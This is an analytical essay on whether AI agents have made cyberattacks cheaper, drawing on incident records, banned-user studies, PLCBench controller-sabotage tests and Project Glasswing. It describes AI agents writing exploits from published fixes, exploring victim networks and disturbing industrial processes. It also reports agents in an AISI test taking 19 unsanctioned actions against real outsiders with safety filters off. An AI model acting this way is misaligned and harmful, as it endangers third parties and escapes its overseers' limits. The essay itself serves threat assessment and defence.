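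AI could help these companies most with upkeep. The Intellexa system offered for about €8 million included a year's warranty, so the seller would have had to keep it working as phones changed. Suppose this took five developers working for a year at $210,000 each, or $1.05 million in total. If AI halved the work, the company would save $525,000, roughly 6 per cent of the price. It might keep the saving as profit, because governments that want phone spyware have few other sellers.

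### Turning security fixes into exploits

Google Threat Intelligence Group presents exploit_agent as part of a broader shift from simple requests to teams of autonomous agents. The system used several frontier models as well as models on private machines, so if one developer had closed the operators' account, they could have continued with another model, though perhaps less successfully.

According to Riley, Google thinks attackers may find studying published fixes, as exploit_agent does, more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because there is limited material to examine. A fix points towards the faulty part of a program, while a search for a zero-day may have to cover the whole program.

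We know much less about how often the system succeeded. Markovic reports that a comment in one of its files refers to it as a "pilot", so its operators may still have been testing it. The server held data stolen from victims, but some of that data may have come from break-ins that didn't involve exploit_agent, since the server also held scripts for guessing passwords. Another script removed malicious files that rival attackers had left on hacked websites. If several groups are breaking into the same sites, each may earn less from a cheap exploit than the number of vulnerable sites suggests.

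The timing is clearer in a case from August, in which attackers had been using two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used AI models to write working exploits, according to Riley. Three days later, the security firm GreyNoise was tracking attackers who had probably also used AI models to write exploits and who went on to hit hundreds of organisations. At one, they took control of the network within minutes.

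One day is much less than the 22-day median in Ablon and Bogart's study, but published flaws are easier to exploit because other people have already described them. Before AI, some experts could already write such exploits within a day. The larger change may be that more people can now do it, and for many more flaws at once.

### Is it the model or everything around it?

AISI's Zero Energy test is some of the best evidence on how much depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. If AISI used much the same harness for both, changing the model was enough to produce this difference. A state with excellent engineers but only an older model might therefore be unable to carry out some attacks.

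There is less evidence on the harness by itself. RUSI cites a Stanford study in which an agentic system outperformed most human professionals in certain kinds of penetration testing on live company networks, but that result measures the model and the harness together. Researchers would have to test several models in the same harness, and the same model in several harnesses, to separate their effects.

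The real cases suggest that a harness matters most for repetitive work. GTG-20006 could have asked Claude to repair one implant without building anything, but it needed a harness to keep checking and repairing its implants without a person asking each time. exploit_agent could also respond to new security fixes while its operators were asleep. I think the model mostly determines how difficult a task the system can complete, while the harness determines how often it can do so without help.

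Private data and expert staff matter more when an attacker wants a specific victim. A criminal can skip a website that the model can't analyse, but an intelligence agency may need to get into one ministry. The agency's records of earlier break-ins could save weeks of searching, and an expert might notice errors in the model's analysis of the network. These advantages are hard for others to acquire, so they favour established agencies even when everyone has the same model and framework.

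### Who benefits from the fixed cost?

Building a harness is a fixed cost that the attacker pays once, however many attacks follow. If ten developers spend a year on one at $210,000 each, the attacker has spent $2.1 million before the first attack.

| User of the harness | Number of targets | Fixed cost per target |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency that builds its own | 20 | $105,000 |
| Criminal group that builds its own | 10,000 | $210 |
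| Anyone who downloads a free one | Any number | Almost nothing |

The fixed cost therefore favours attackers with many targets, who are often criminals. But a state can more easily raise $2.1 million before it has attacked anyone, and the $105,000 it spends per target is only slightly more than governments typically paid for a single exploit in 2017.

A harness may cost much less. A criminal used an AI coding chatbot to build the system behind the six-hour campaign, although the instructions for its agents already existed. If one developer can build a harness in two weeks, it costs about $8,000, which even a small criminal group could afford.

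Training a frontier model is a far larger fixed cost. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan says that Mythos appeared to need a huge amount of computing power, so he expects export controls on chips to limit access to models this capable for a while. But attackers don't need to train a model if they can download one as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Export controls could still limit how many copies of such a model an attacker can run at once, which matters more for attacking thousands of organisations than for spying on one.

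Free frameworks have a disadvantage for spies, because security companies can also download them and learn to recognise the traces they leave. Defenders can't study a private framework until they find it in use. That may be why the China-linked group was building its own even though Artex and PentAGI were free.

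## Do attack records show that costs have fallen?

If AI has made offensive cyber tools cheaper, attackers should be using more of them, more people should be attacking, and exploits should appear sooner after flaws become known. The main sources of evidence are AI companies' records of banned users and governments' counts of incidents, neither of which was designed to measure what an attack costs.

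### What 832 banned users wanted

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

| What users wanted from Claude | Share of accounts |
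|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help building tools, the work that AI is supposed to have made cheaper. But the top category is broad enough to include custom scripts and software for managing online accounts automatically, which few people would call weapons. A user could also count towards the 69 per cent without ever attacking anyone.

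The 6.5 per cent is harder to interpret. Many of the users may never have got into a network, and others may have preferred to do the work inside one by hand. Anthropic's bans could also lower the figure, because a user banned while still writing malware never gets to ask for help inside a network. The low share is therefore poor evidence that AI is bad at this work. AISI's tests and the Chinese campaign of 2025 both show that AI can do it.

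Guru and colleagues selected these 832 accounts from a larger number that Anthropic banned, because they had enough detail to classify. This selection probably excludes people who asked a few questions and left, as well as careful attackers who spread their work over several accounts or companies. The percentages describe well-documented misuse of Claude and may not hold for attackers in general.

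The same data offer some evidence on who can take part in attacks. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users tried about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI can now carry out the later stages of an attack for less skilled people. That may be true, but without a figure from before AI we can't tell whether the gap between the two groups has narrowed. The counts also don't measure whether the techniques worked.

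### Why the risk ratings rose

Anthropic's systems gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated things with less effort.

The score adds up three components: the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Many risk formulas multiply such components, so a zero in one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them so that someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a high score. That makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate first, but it also means that scores can rise without a rise in successful attacks. Guru and colleagues themselves say that the scores don't predict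 success.

Very different changes in the number of accounts could also produce the same rise in the share. Suppose the first half of the year had 100 accounts at medium risk or higher and 200 at lower risk. The riskier group's share would reach 56 per cent if that group grew to about 255 and the other stayed the same, or if it stayed at 100 and the other shrank to about 79. The second could happen, for example, if investigators stopped writing up minor cases in detail. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

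They also point to a change in the mix of requests. Requests to look for accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9 per cent more common, and those for automated data theft 6.2 per cent. Requests for phishing help fell by 8.6 per cent and requests to develop capabilities by 12 per cent. This supports their view that users were moving from preparation to live attacks, though most of these changes are small.

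The 12 per cent fall is the most interesting of these numbers for the cost of tools. It could mean that building a tool now takes fewer requests, or that attackers have less need for custom tools when an agent can use ordinary hacking software. Despite the overall fall, Guru and colleagues saw more specialised users building exploitation tools, remote-access malware and systems for controlling infected machines in the second half of the year, while more low- and mid-skilled users asked for help with live attacks. They give no counts for either group, so we can't tell whether Claude's users as a whole were building more weapons by the end of the year.

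Guru and colleagues also found that a user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, accounting for roughly 8 per cent of the variation. This fits the idea that AI can stand in for skill. But the rest of the score includes how much the model contributed, and a beginner usually needs more from the model than an expert. The design of the score may therefore have produced some of the weak correlation.

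### Britain's incident counts

The NCSC counts incidents in years that run from September to August. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) gives the latest figures, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike* (2025) gives the earlier ones.

| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | n/a | n/a | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
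| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

In the latest year, reports rose by 6 per cent, but incidents that needed support fell by 21 per cent and nationally significant ones by 61 per cent. If AI had given many more attackers the means to do serious damage, the number of nationally significant incidents should have risen.

The fall is weak evidence, though, because the number had more than doubled the year before, when AI was much less useful to attackers. As late as early 2025, state groups that tried Gemini mostly failed to achieve anything new. Something other than AI, such as one campaign with many victims or a change in how the NCSC rates incidents, must have caused most of that rise and may have caused the fall. The yearly totals of 89, 204 and 80 vary so much that nobody could have detected an extra 20 incidents caused by AI in the latest year.

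The count also ends in August 2026, just before the period in which the NCSC reports a rise in AI-assisted attacks. It is a poor measure of criminals' clearest gain, the ability to attack victims who used to be too small to be worth the effort. A small business that loses its customer data won't appear in the last column and may never contact the NCSC.

Damage figures have a different problem, because one or two large attacks can change a year's total, whatever the attackers spent on them. Constantin cites government research that puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at £14.7 billion a year. Jaguar Land Rover alone reported about £196 million in direct costs from one attack in 2025.

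One widely reported number probably makes the trend look worse than it was. In June 2026 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said in a speech that the agency had handled about 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, electricity and water. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) says these happened between January and May. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* says they happened over the twelve months to May. The longer period is more plausible, because 200 in five months would mean 480 infrastructure incidents a year, and the NCSC gave support in only 337 incidents of all kinds in the year to August.

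New Zealand's figures are more suggestive. NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026) describes a sharp rise in reported incidents and financial losses between July and September, when criminals took up the attack framework Artex. However, "highest in two years" implies a comparably busy quarter in about 2024, before such frameworks existed. NCSC NZ's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026) also reports three "highly significant" incidents in the first quarter of 2026, the first since 2021/22, but three is too few to establish a trend.

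### How soon attackers exploit a new flaw

The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack should be a better test, because it depends directly on how long an exploit takes to write. That time has fallen. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* reported in January 2024 that the time between a security update and attacks on unpatched systems was already shrinking. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* reported in May 2025 that it had "shrunk to days" and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. In the PaperCut case of August 2026, researchers using AI models had working exploits within a day.

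Much of the fall therefore came before research-capable models, and that part may have been the more valuable to attackers. Suppose half of the organisations using a product install a fix within 30 days, and half of the remainder do so in each 30 days after that. If an attacker takes 22 days to write an exploit, 60 per cent of the organisations are still exposed. If it takes 5 days, 89 per cent are, which is about one and a half times as many. Cutting the time from 5 days to 1 raises the figure only to 98 per cent. AI can still save the attacker four days of wages, but it can't add many victims if attackers were already exploiting the product within a week.

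Just Security estimates that attackers exploit only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities. If exploits are getting cheaper to build, attackers should start using some of the flaws they used to ignore. The share exploited may not rise, however, because AI is also increasing the number of discovered flaws. If attackers go from exploiting 6 flaws in 100 to 10 in 300, they are using two-thirds more flaws, but the share falls to about 3 per cent.

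Yearly counts of zero-days used in attacks include only those that investigators catch, so they are an imperfect test of whether weapons are cheaper. A zero-day that a spy uses against a single ministry may go unnoticed for years, while one that a criminal uses against thousands of companies is likely to be discovered within days. If attackers become less careful with their zero-days because AI makes replacements cheap, investigators will catch a larger share, and the count will rise faster than the supply. The count also doesn't distinguish zero-days built with AI from those bought from a broker.

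Defenders' records have changed far more than attackers'. According to Martin, Horne said in November that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. The British government's Project DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government networks, began as a four-week pilot and went on to find "hundreds of potential security issues".

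Finding a flaw takes much the same work whether the finder means to fix it or exploit it, so the surge in patches is probably the best large-scale evidence that finding flaws has become cheaper. However, companies are also searching harder, and many of the flaws would be useless to an attacker. The surge is weaker evidence of who can do the searching. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, credits AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

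### The rise since September

For months there was no sign of a matching surge in attacks. In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies said that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Three months later, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws.

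On 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving attack frameworks. One reported victim was the European Commission, which attackers compromised in October, apparently using Artex.

The two November statements may both be correct, even though they appear to conflict. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks a month, 5 of them with AI. If many attackers then switch to an AI framework, 40 of the 100 might involve AI a few months later. AI-assisted attacks would have risen eightfold with no change in the total. The NCSC has not published a figure for the rise it reported, so it's hard to say how much of it comes from new attacks and how much from existing attackers using new tools.

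The NCSC attributes the increase largely to free frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Compared with people working without them, the frameworks search faster and more thoroughly, adapt immediately after failures, and cost little to run on many targets. The NCSC handles real incidents, and its explanation is the most direct official statement that attacks have become cheaper.

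But the statement is about running attacks, not building weapons. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and Martin quotes its view that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. An attacker who finds one this way saves the cost of searching and doesn't need an exploit.

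### How well did the official forecasts do?

| Published | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Little help with malware and exploits for organised crime over the next two years | Too low by the end of the period |
| May 2025 | More attacks by existing methods; fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 | Right about methods; automation came sooner than expected |
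| June 2026 | A transformation within months | Partly borne out since September |
| November 2026 | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure highly likely by 2028 | Open |

In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC expected minimal uplift in malware and exploits for organised criminals and mid-level states, moderate uplift for beginners (from a low base), and a "realistic possibility" of uplift for the most capable states. It expected AI to give all of them almost no help with moving through networks. This was a fair description of 2024, but by September 2025 the Chinese group GTG-1002 had agents doing most of the work of an intrusion. The NCSC had assumed no major breakthrough in AI and had warned that one would matter most for malware and zero-days.

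In that assessment, the NCSC also wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would show that attackers were using AI effectively. By that test, attackers had hardly begun to do so by August 2026, since British records showed reports up only 6 per cent and serious incidents down. Yet by then Anthropic and Google had caught many attackers using AI effectively. The test does not detect them because an attacker can use AI to do the same work with fewer people, which leaves the victims' records unchanged.

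In May 2025 the NCSC expected that skilled people would still be needed in advanced attacks until at least 2027. Google has since reported exploit_agent, which it believes broke into systems without human involvement. The forecast may still hold, because the NCSC might not count using published fixes to attack websites as an advanced attack.

The NCSC's predictions about who would benefit have proved less accurate. It expected AI to improve zero-day discovery for skilled groups able to adapt models or build their own, though it added that "technical surprise is likely". A year later, one hacktivist with stolen API keys used an ordinary Claude model to make a working zero-day exploit.

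The Five Eyes forecast is hard to score because the agencies didn't say what would count as a transformation. A rise in AI-assisted attacks within three months fits the forecast, but many other outcomes would too.

The newest forecasts run to 2028, the end of the period covered by NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). In its annual review, published in November, the agency considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by then. Judging by public evidence about Russian and Chinese groups, this has arguably happened already. The ransomware forecast is bolder, but it could come true without any fall in costs, for example if attackers added a small AI component to expensive malware. A forecast from Horne's June speech is more relevant to cost. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK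 Infrastructure*, the NCSC thinks attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. This has always taken a lot of labour because old equipment varies so much.

On 1 December, a week after saying that attackers were doing nothing new, the NCSC changed its tone. In its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC was responding to the two OpenAI models that had solved AISI's Zero Energy test, and that it wants organisations to install fixes within hours. The November statement described what attackers were doing with the models they had, while the December one was about models whose full abilities ordinary customers can't use. The test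 result can justify the December warning, but it isn't a record of attacks.

### What the records miss

Investigators usually can't tell from a finished piece of malware whether a person or a model wrote it, though they could from the style of the code in the criminal zero-day of May 2026. They are much more likely to be able to tell when an attacker uses a public framework, because frameworks generate a lot of detectable activity and analysts can study them in advance. Some of the rise since September could therefore be attacks that analysts would earlier have attributed to a person. The bias could later reverse. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth, which would make AI-assisted attacks seem to decline even as they became more dangerous.

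AI companies see only the people who use their own models. If stricter safeguards drive casual criminals from Claude to open-weight models, the share of serious attackers among Anthropic's users will rise, even if attackers as a whole haven't changed. That could have contributed to the increase from 33 to 56 per cent. It would also make Anthropic's data less representative over time, because the users who leave are those who can manage with a cheap model.

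Political conflict raises the number of attacks regardless of technology. Horne linked about three-quarters of the past year's attacks on British infrastructure to hostile states, which attack for political reasons and will spend more when the stakes are high. The UK and the EU blame Russia's FSB for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. Constantin reports that 500,000 people could have lost power if it had succeeded, more than twice as many as in Sandworm's first blackout. Attack counts include such an attack but don't measure how much work it took.

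The organisations that publish these records also have their own interests. The NCSC's annual review announced £130 million for two AI defence programmes, and a growing threat helps to justify such spending. But for months after its June warning, the agency continued to acknowledge that it had seen no surge in exploitation, which makes its later report of a rise more credible.

Even a complete record of successful attacks could fail to show a large fall in costs, because defenders are getting better too. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, since they control the systems under attack, although one of its senior technologists, Dave Chismon, thinks AI will favour attackers in the short term. Suppose attackers used to make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed in 100. If AI lets them make 5,000 for the same money, but better defences cut their success rate from 10 per cent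 to 2, they still succeed 100 times. Each attempt would cost a fifth as much, but the cost of each success and the number of incidents would stay the same.

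## What stays slow or expensive even with capable models?

Suppose a state wants to stop a city's water supply for a week. Its hackers have to get into the water company's network, find the computers that run the pumps, learn how the plant responds to commands, and rehearse the attack. They also have to stay unnoticed, avoid hurting anyone unintentionally, and usually get permission. These steps are part of "everything else" in the formula for total time, so they limit how soon the attack can happen even if a model writes the code in an afternoon.

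### Getting in and looking around

Most of AISI's attack simulations start after the intruder has entered the network, so they don't measure what entry costs. The evidence that AI makes entry cheaper is mainly about deceptive emails. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on phishing emails written by AI than on traditional ones. If an attacker emails 20 employees of one company and each has a 2 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 33 per cent. If AI raises each person's chance to 9 per cent, the chance that at least one clicks rises to 85 per cent. A second login check or security software may still stop the attacker after a click, but the gain is large even for an attacker who needs to get into one particular company.

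A case from Mexico gives some idea of how much faster AI can explore a network. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos studied the break-in at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The attacker asked Claude to explore the utility's office network and seems to have had no plan to attack industrial equipment. Within hours, Claude had found a server connecting the office network to the control systems and identified it as an important target.

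Sandworm took about five months in 2014 to get from Ukrainian energy firms' office networks to their industrial control systems. Comparing Claude's progress with Sandworm's overstates what AI achieved, because Claude only found a server that could lead to its target's control systems. It failed to guess the server's password, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker using Claude ever reached those systems.

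Dragos says AI cut tool development from days or weeks to hours. The tools relied on publicly known techniques, and Dragos concludes that current models don't give attackers new industrial capabilities. The models do make industrial systems more visible to intruders already in the office network. A criminal who knows nothing about water treatment may now learn from a model that a nearby server controls a water plant, so more people could try to attack one.

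### Why sabotage needs one site and a place to practise

Industrial plants usually control pumps, valves and heaters with a programmable logic controller, a small computer that reads sensors and sends commands many times a second. Two plants can use the same controller for different jobs, so a command that opens a valve at one may do nothing at the other. The controller's program may also undo a saboteur's change, for example by turning a heater back down when the temperature rises.

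An attacker targeting an industrial plant needs to know that plant in detail and have a realistic place to test. Someone writing an exploit for an office program can install the program on a laptop and try again after each failure. Industrial equipment may be expensive or out of production, and a copy is only useful if its settings match the victim's. Testing on matching equipment could have revealed the addressing mistake that spoiled much of Sandworm's 2016 malware.

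*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this knowledge an AI agent can work out by itself. The researchers connected four commercial controllers to simulations of four industrial processes, such as heating a tank or balancing the levels in several. Five models each made three attempts at every combination of controller and process, for 240 attempts in total. Each time, the agent had network access to the controller, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some live readings. It did not have the controller's program or know which settings affected the process.

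| Stage reached | Attempts, of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service on the network | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a setting that affects the process | 137 |
| Disturbed the process for at least 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, and at least once with every combination of controller and process. It accounted for 38 of the 75 successes across all models. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 5 of its 48 attempts. An attempt took about half an hour of controller time on average. GPT-5.5 dates from spring 2026, and later models have done much better on other hacking tests, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

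The attempts' success depended heavily on the make of controller. On two of the controllers, almost every attempt got as far as reading data, but on each of the other two, only 12 of 60 did. Zhou and colleagues think unfamiliar equipment slows attackers but doesn't provide lasting protection, and GPT-5.5's results support this view.

The need for a place to practise seems more likely to remain. The agents learned by changing settings and watching how the process reacted. A real attacker who worked this way would be experimenting on the victim. In 40 attempts, the agent disturbed the process but didn't reach its goal. In a working plant, any of those disturbances could have alerted an operator, who might have taken over by hand or disconnected the controller. Zhou and colleagues did not test how operators would respond, whether equipment would break, or whether the effects would spread through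 a plant. Keeping a process in a harmful state for thirty seconds also doesn't show that an attacker could cut off water for a week.

Mythos Preview eventually completed the seven-step industrial range in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, but that range has the same limitation, because AISI left the network undefended.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 sources on AI and critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It found that AI can make it easier to move from office systems to industrial ones, but that an effective attack still depends on understanding the process, its safety limits and the engineering of the particular site. The review's search ended in January 2026, before the PLCBench results, which suggest that a good model can learn some of this during the attack if it can see how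 the plant reacts.

### Stolen documents and simulated plants

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) argues that a model can combine manuals, job adverts, procurement notices and forum posts into a profile of a plant's likely equipment before an attacker breaks in. It suggests that this profile could be more accurate than the defenders' own understanding of their plant. That is plausible for old sites with poor records, but the paper provides no measurements to support it.

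Zhou and colleagues measured the value of better information by repeating 90 of their attempts and giving the agents more readings from inside the process. Successes rose from 38 to 57, although the agents were no better at reaching the controller. Stolen engineering documents wouldn't supply live readings, but they could provide some of the same information, such as which tank feeds which and when the safety system cuts in. The Russian espionage group that worked out the design of a drone vision system within days had that kind of material.

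Attackers could practise in simulation. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the real controllers with a software version, the agents changed a relevant setting in all 60 attempts and reached the harmful goal in 30. With the real controllers, they changed a relevant setting in only 137 of 240 attempts. Among attempts that got that far, success rates were similar, at 50 per cent in software and 55 per cent on real equipment. The software was therefore a good guide to how the process would react, but an attacker who rehearsed only in software would have missed the difficulty of operating the real controllers, which stopped 98 of the 240 attempts.

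AI can probably write such a simulation cheaply, since that is ordinary programming. But somebody still has to find out how large the tanks are, how quickly they fill and what the control program does. If those facts are wrong, the attack may work in the simulation but fail on the real system. AI therefore makes stealing engineering documents both more valuable and more necessary for a saboteur.

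### Side effects, secrecy, money and permission

Current evidence suggests that AI agents can make side effects harder to control. In the July test, agents acted against real outsiders. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts, according to its report, quoted in Willison (2026). The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. The agents' safety filters were off, as they would be in many real attacks.

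A government running a secret operation would care if its AI agent attacked the wrong target, such as an ally's hospital. It could restrict the agent or have someone watch it, but either would use up some of the time that AI saved. A criminal may not care if an agent breaks into the wrong company. People can lose control of their tools too, as the Russian state hacking group Sandworm did when its NotPetya malware reached a Russian oil company.

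The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps attackers stay hidden. AI agents have already repaired implants that security products had learned to detect. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* points out that a saboteur in an industrial plant often uses the same software as the engineers, so defenders have to judge an action by its timing and context. The paper adds that models can help an attacker find out what triggers an alarm. But this takes trial and error, and each error may set off an alarm. AISI's early ranges didn't penalise alerts, so they provide little evidence on whether an agent can stay hidden for months.

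AI may also reduce the consequences for attackers when an attack is discovered. CSIS argues that it removes clues investigators use to identify them, such as a programmer's habits or mistakes in a foreign language. A state that doesn't expect to be identified has less reason to spend months keeping an attack hidden.

AI has most clearly reduced the work of handling stolen data. In the Mexican campaign, GPT models analysed what the attacker collected and produced structured reports in Spanish while the break-ins were still going on. There is much less evidence about ransoms. A model can translate and draft messages, but the victim still decides whether to pay and how long to take, and the criminal still has to turn the payment into money that is safe to spend.

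Government approval may be the hardest step for AI to speed up. Before a government sabotages another country's power supply, lawyers may check whether it is legal, diplomats may consider how the target will respond, and an intelligence agency may object that the attack would expose access it uses for spying. AI could prepare the paperwork faster. But if AI lets hackers propose five times as many operations and the same officials review them, each proposal could wait longer. There is little public evidence either way. Criminals don't need approval, which is one reason AI can speed up their attacks more easily than a state's.

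### Damage that needs none of this

Many damaging attacks don't require most of this slow or expensive work. The attacker in Mexico failed to reach the water utility's control systems but took vast amounts of government data and civilian records in the same campaign. According to CSIS, one capable person directed the campaign against nine agencies. CSIS also cites Palo Alto Networks, which found that weaknesses in how organisations check identity, such as stolen passwords, played a material part in almost 90 per cent of its investigations.

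Destructive attacks can be simple too. Attackers don't need to know how a substation works to build a wiper that erases a power company's office computers. NotPetya, a fairly simple wiper, did more harm than either of Sandworm's first two blackouts. AI can therefore already help someone who wants to cause loss and confusion, even if they have no industrial test site.

A simple wiper can't cause a chosen physical effect at a chosen time, and a victim with good backups may have its office computers running again within days. The costs of learning a site and rehearsing an attack fall mainly on attackers who need precision, and these are mostly states. Even states can settle for simpler sabotage, as Sandworm did in 2022.

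### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

Defenders could push attackers' costs back up by fixing flaws first, so that exploits become scarcer and stop working sooner. Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt to do this.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws in the project's first weeks. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

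Fixing flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

By November the backlog was far larger. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for open-source software:

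| Stage, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed only about 12 per cent of the 5,087 reports from Anthropic. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard's count in early September as 421 fixes, which implies about 26 fixes a week since then. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the rest. Some reports will turn out to be false alarms that need no fix, though, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without a check by an outside firm.

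Companies that repair their own software have moved faster than open-source projects. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool used the ordinary Opus 4.7 model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who have to reproduce a flaw reported by a stranger before they can act on it. The company and open-source rates cover different software and different kinds of flaw, but they suggest that repairs are limited more by maintainers' time than by AI's ability to write them.

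Critics doubt the programme has achieved even this much. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which is more detailed than the dashboard, and just 15 new ones since September. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, so it has a commercial interest here, as does Anthropic.

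KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it partly justified. It points out that the public count covers only open-source software, so it leaves out any flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly fixes in its own product. The public figures may therefore miss much of the programme's benefit.

Not every flaw that AI finds would have been useful to an attacker. Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. VulnCheck also reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and confirmed six, all of low severity. The outside firms judged 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but Anthropic's definition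 of "real" includes bugs that a maintainer sees no need to fix, so their figure doesn't directly contradict curl's rejections.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful programme to fix flaws before attackers can use them would also leave few exploited. Many of the flaws had been public for only a few months, so attackers may still exploit more of them.

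The duplicates are more relevant to the price of exploits. By November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from 2 in September. Garrity had also found 18 flaws that somebody fixed before Anthropic reported them. If many people with similar models now find the same flaws, a secret exploit will lose its value much sooner than those in Ablon and Bogart's data did. The duplicates are only weak evidence of this, because Claude may have reported some flaws twice.

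### From a published fix to an installed one

Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws only up to the release of a fix, and the company notes that a released fix isn't necessarily widely installed. It also says that much of the real harm in cybersecurity comes from publicly known flaws that have been fixed on only some devices.

Organisations usually take weeks to months to install a fix, but CSIS says attackers now start scanning for a new flaw within minutes of its announcement. The software industry's usual rule is to wait about 45 days after a fix before publishing details of the flaw, to give users time to update. That delay protects users less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

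More fixes also mean more exposure for anyone who installs them slowly. Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to install each fix. If its suppliers publish 10 serious fixes a month, it has about 10 publicly known holes at any time. If they publish 50 a month, it has about 50, and it would have to install each fix within 6 days to get back to 10. An increase of this size is realistic, since Anthropic mentions a Palo Alto Networks release in May with over five times the usual number of fixes.

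Until an organisation installs a published fix, it is less secure against attackers who didn't know about the flaw, because the fix shows them where to look. The risk from attackers who already knew is unchanged. One update can contain dozens of fixes, so installing five times as many needn't take five times the work, though testing the update first may still take just as long.

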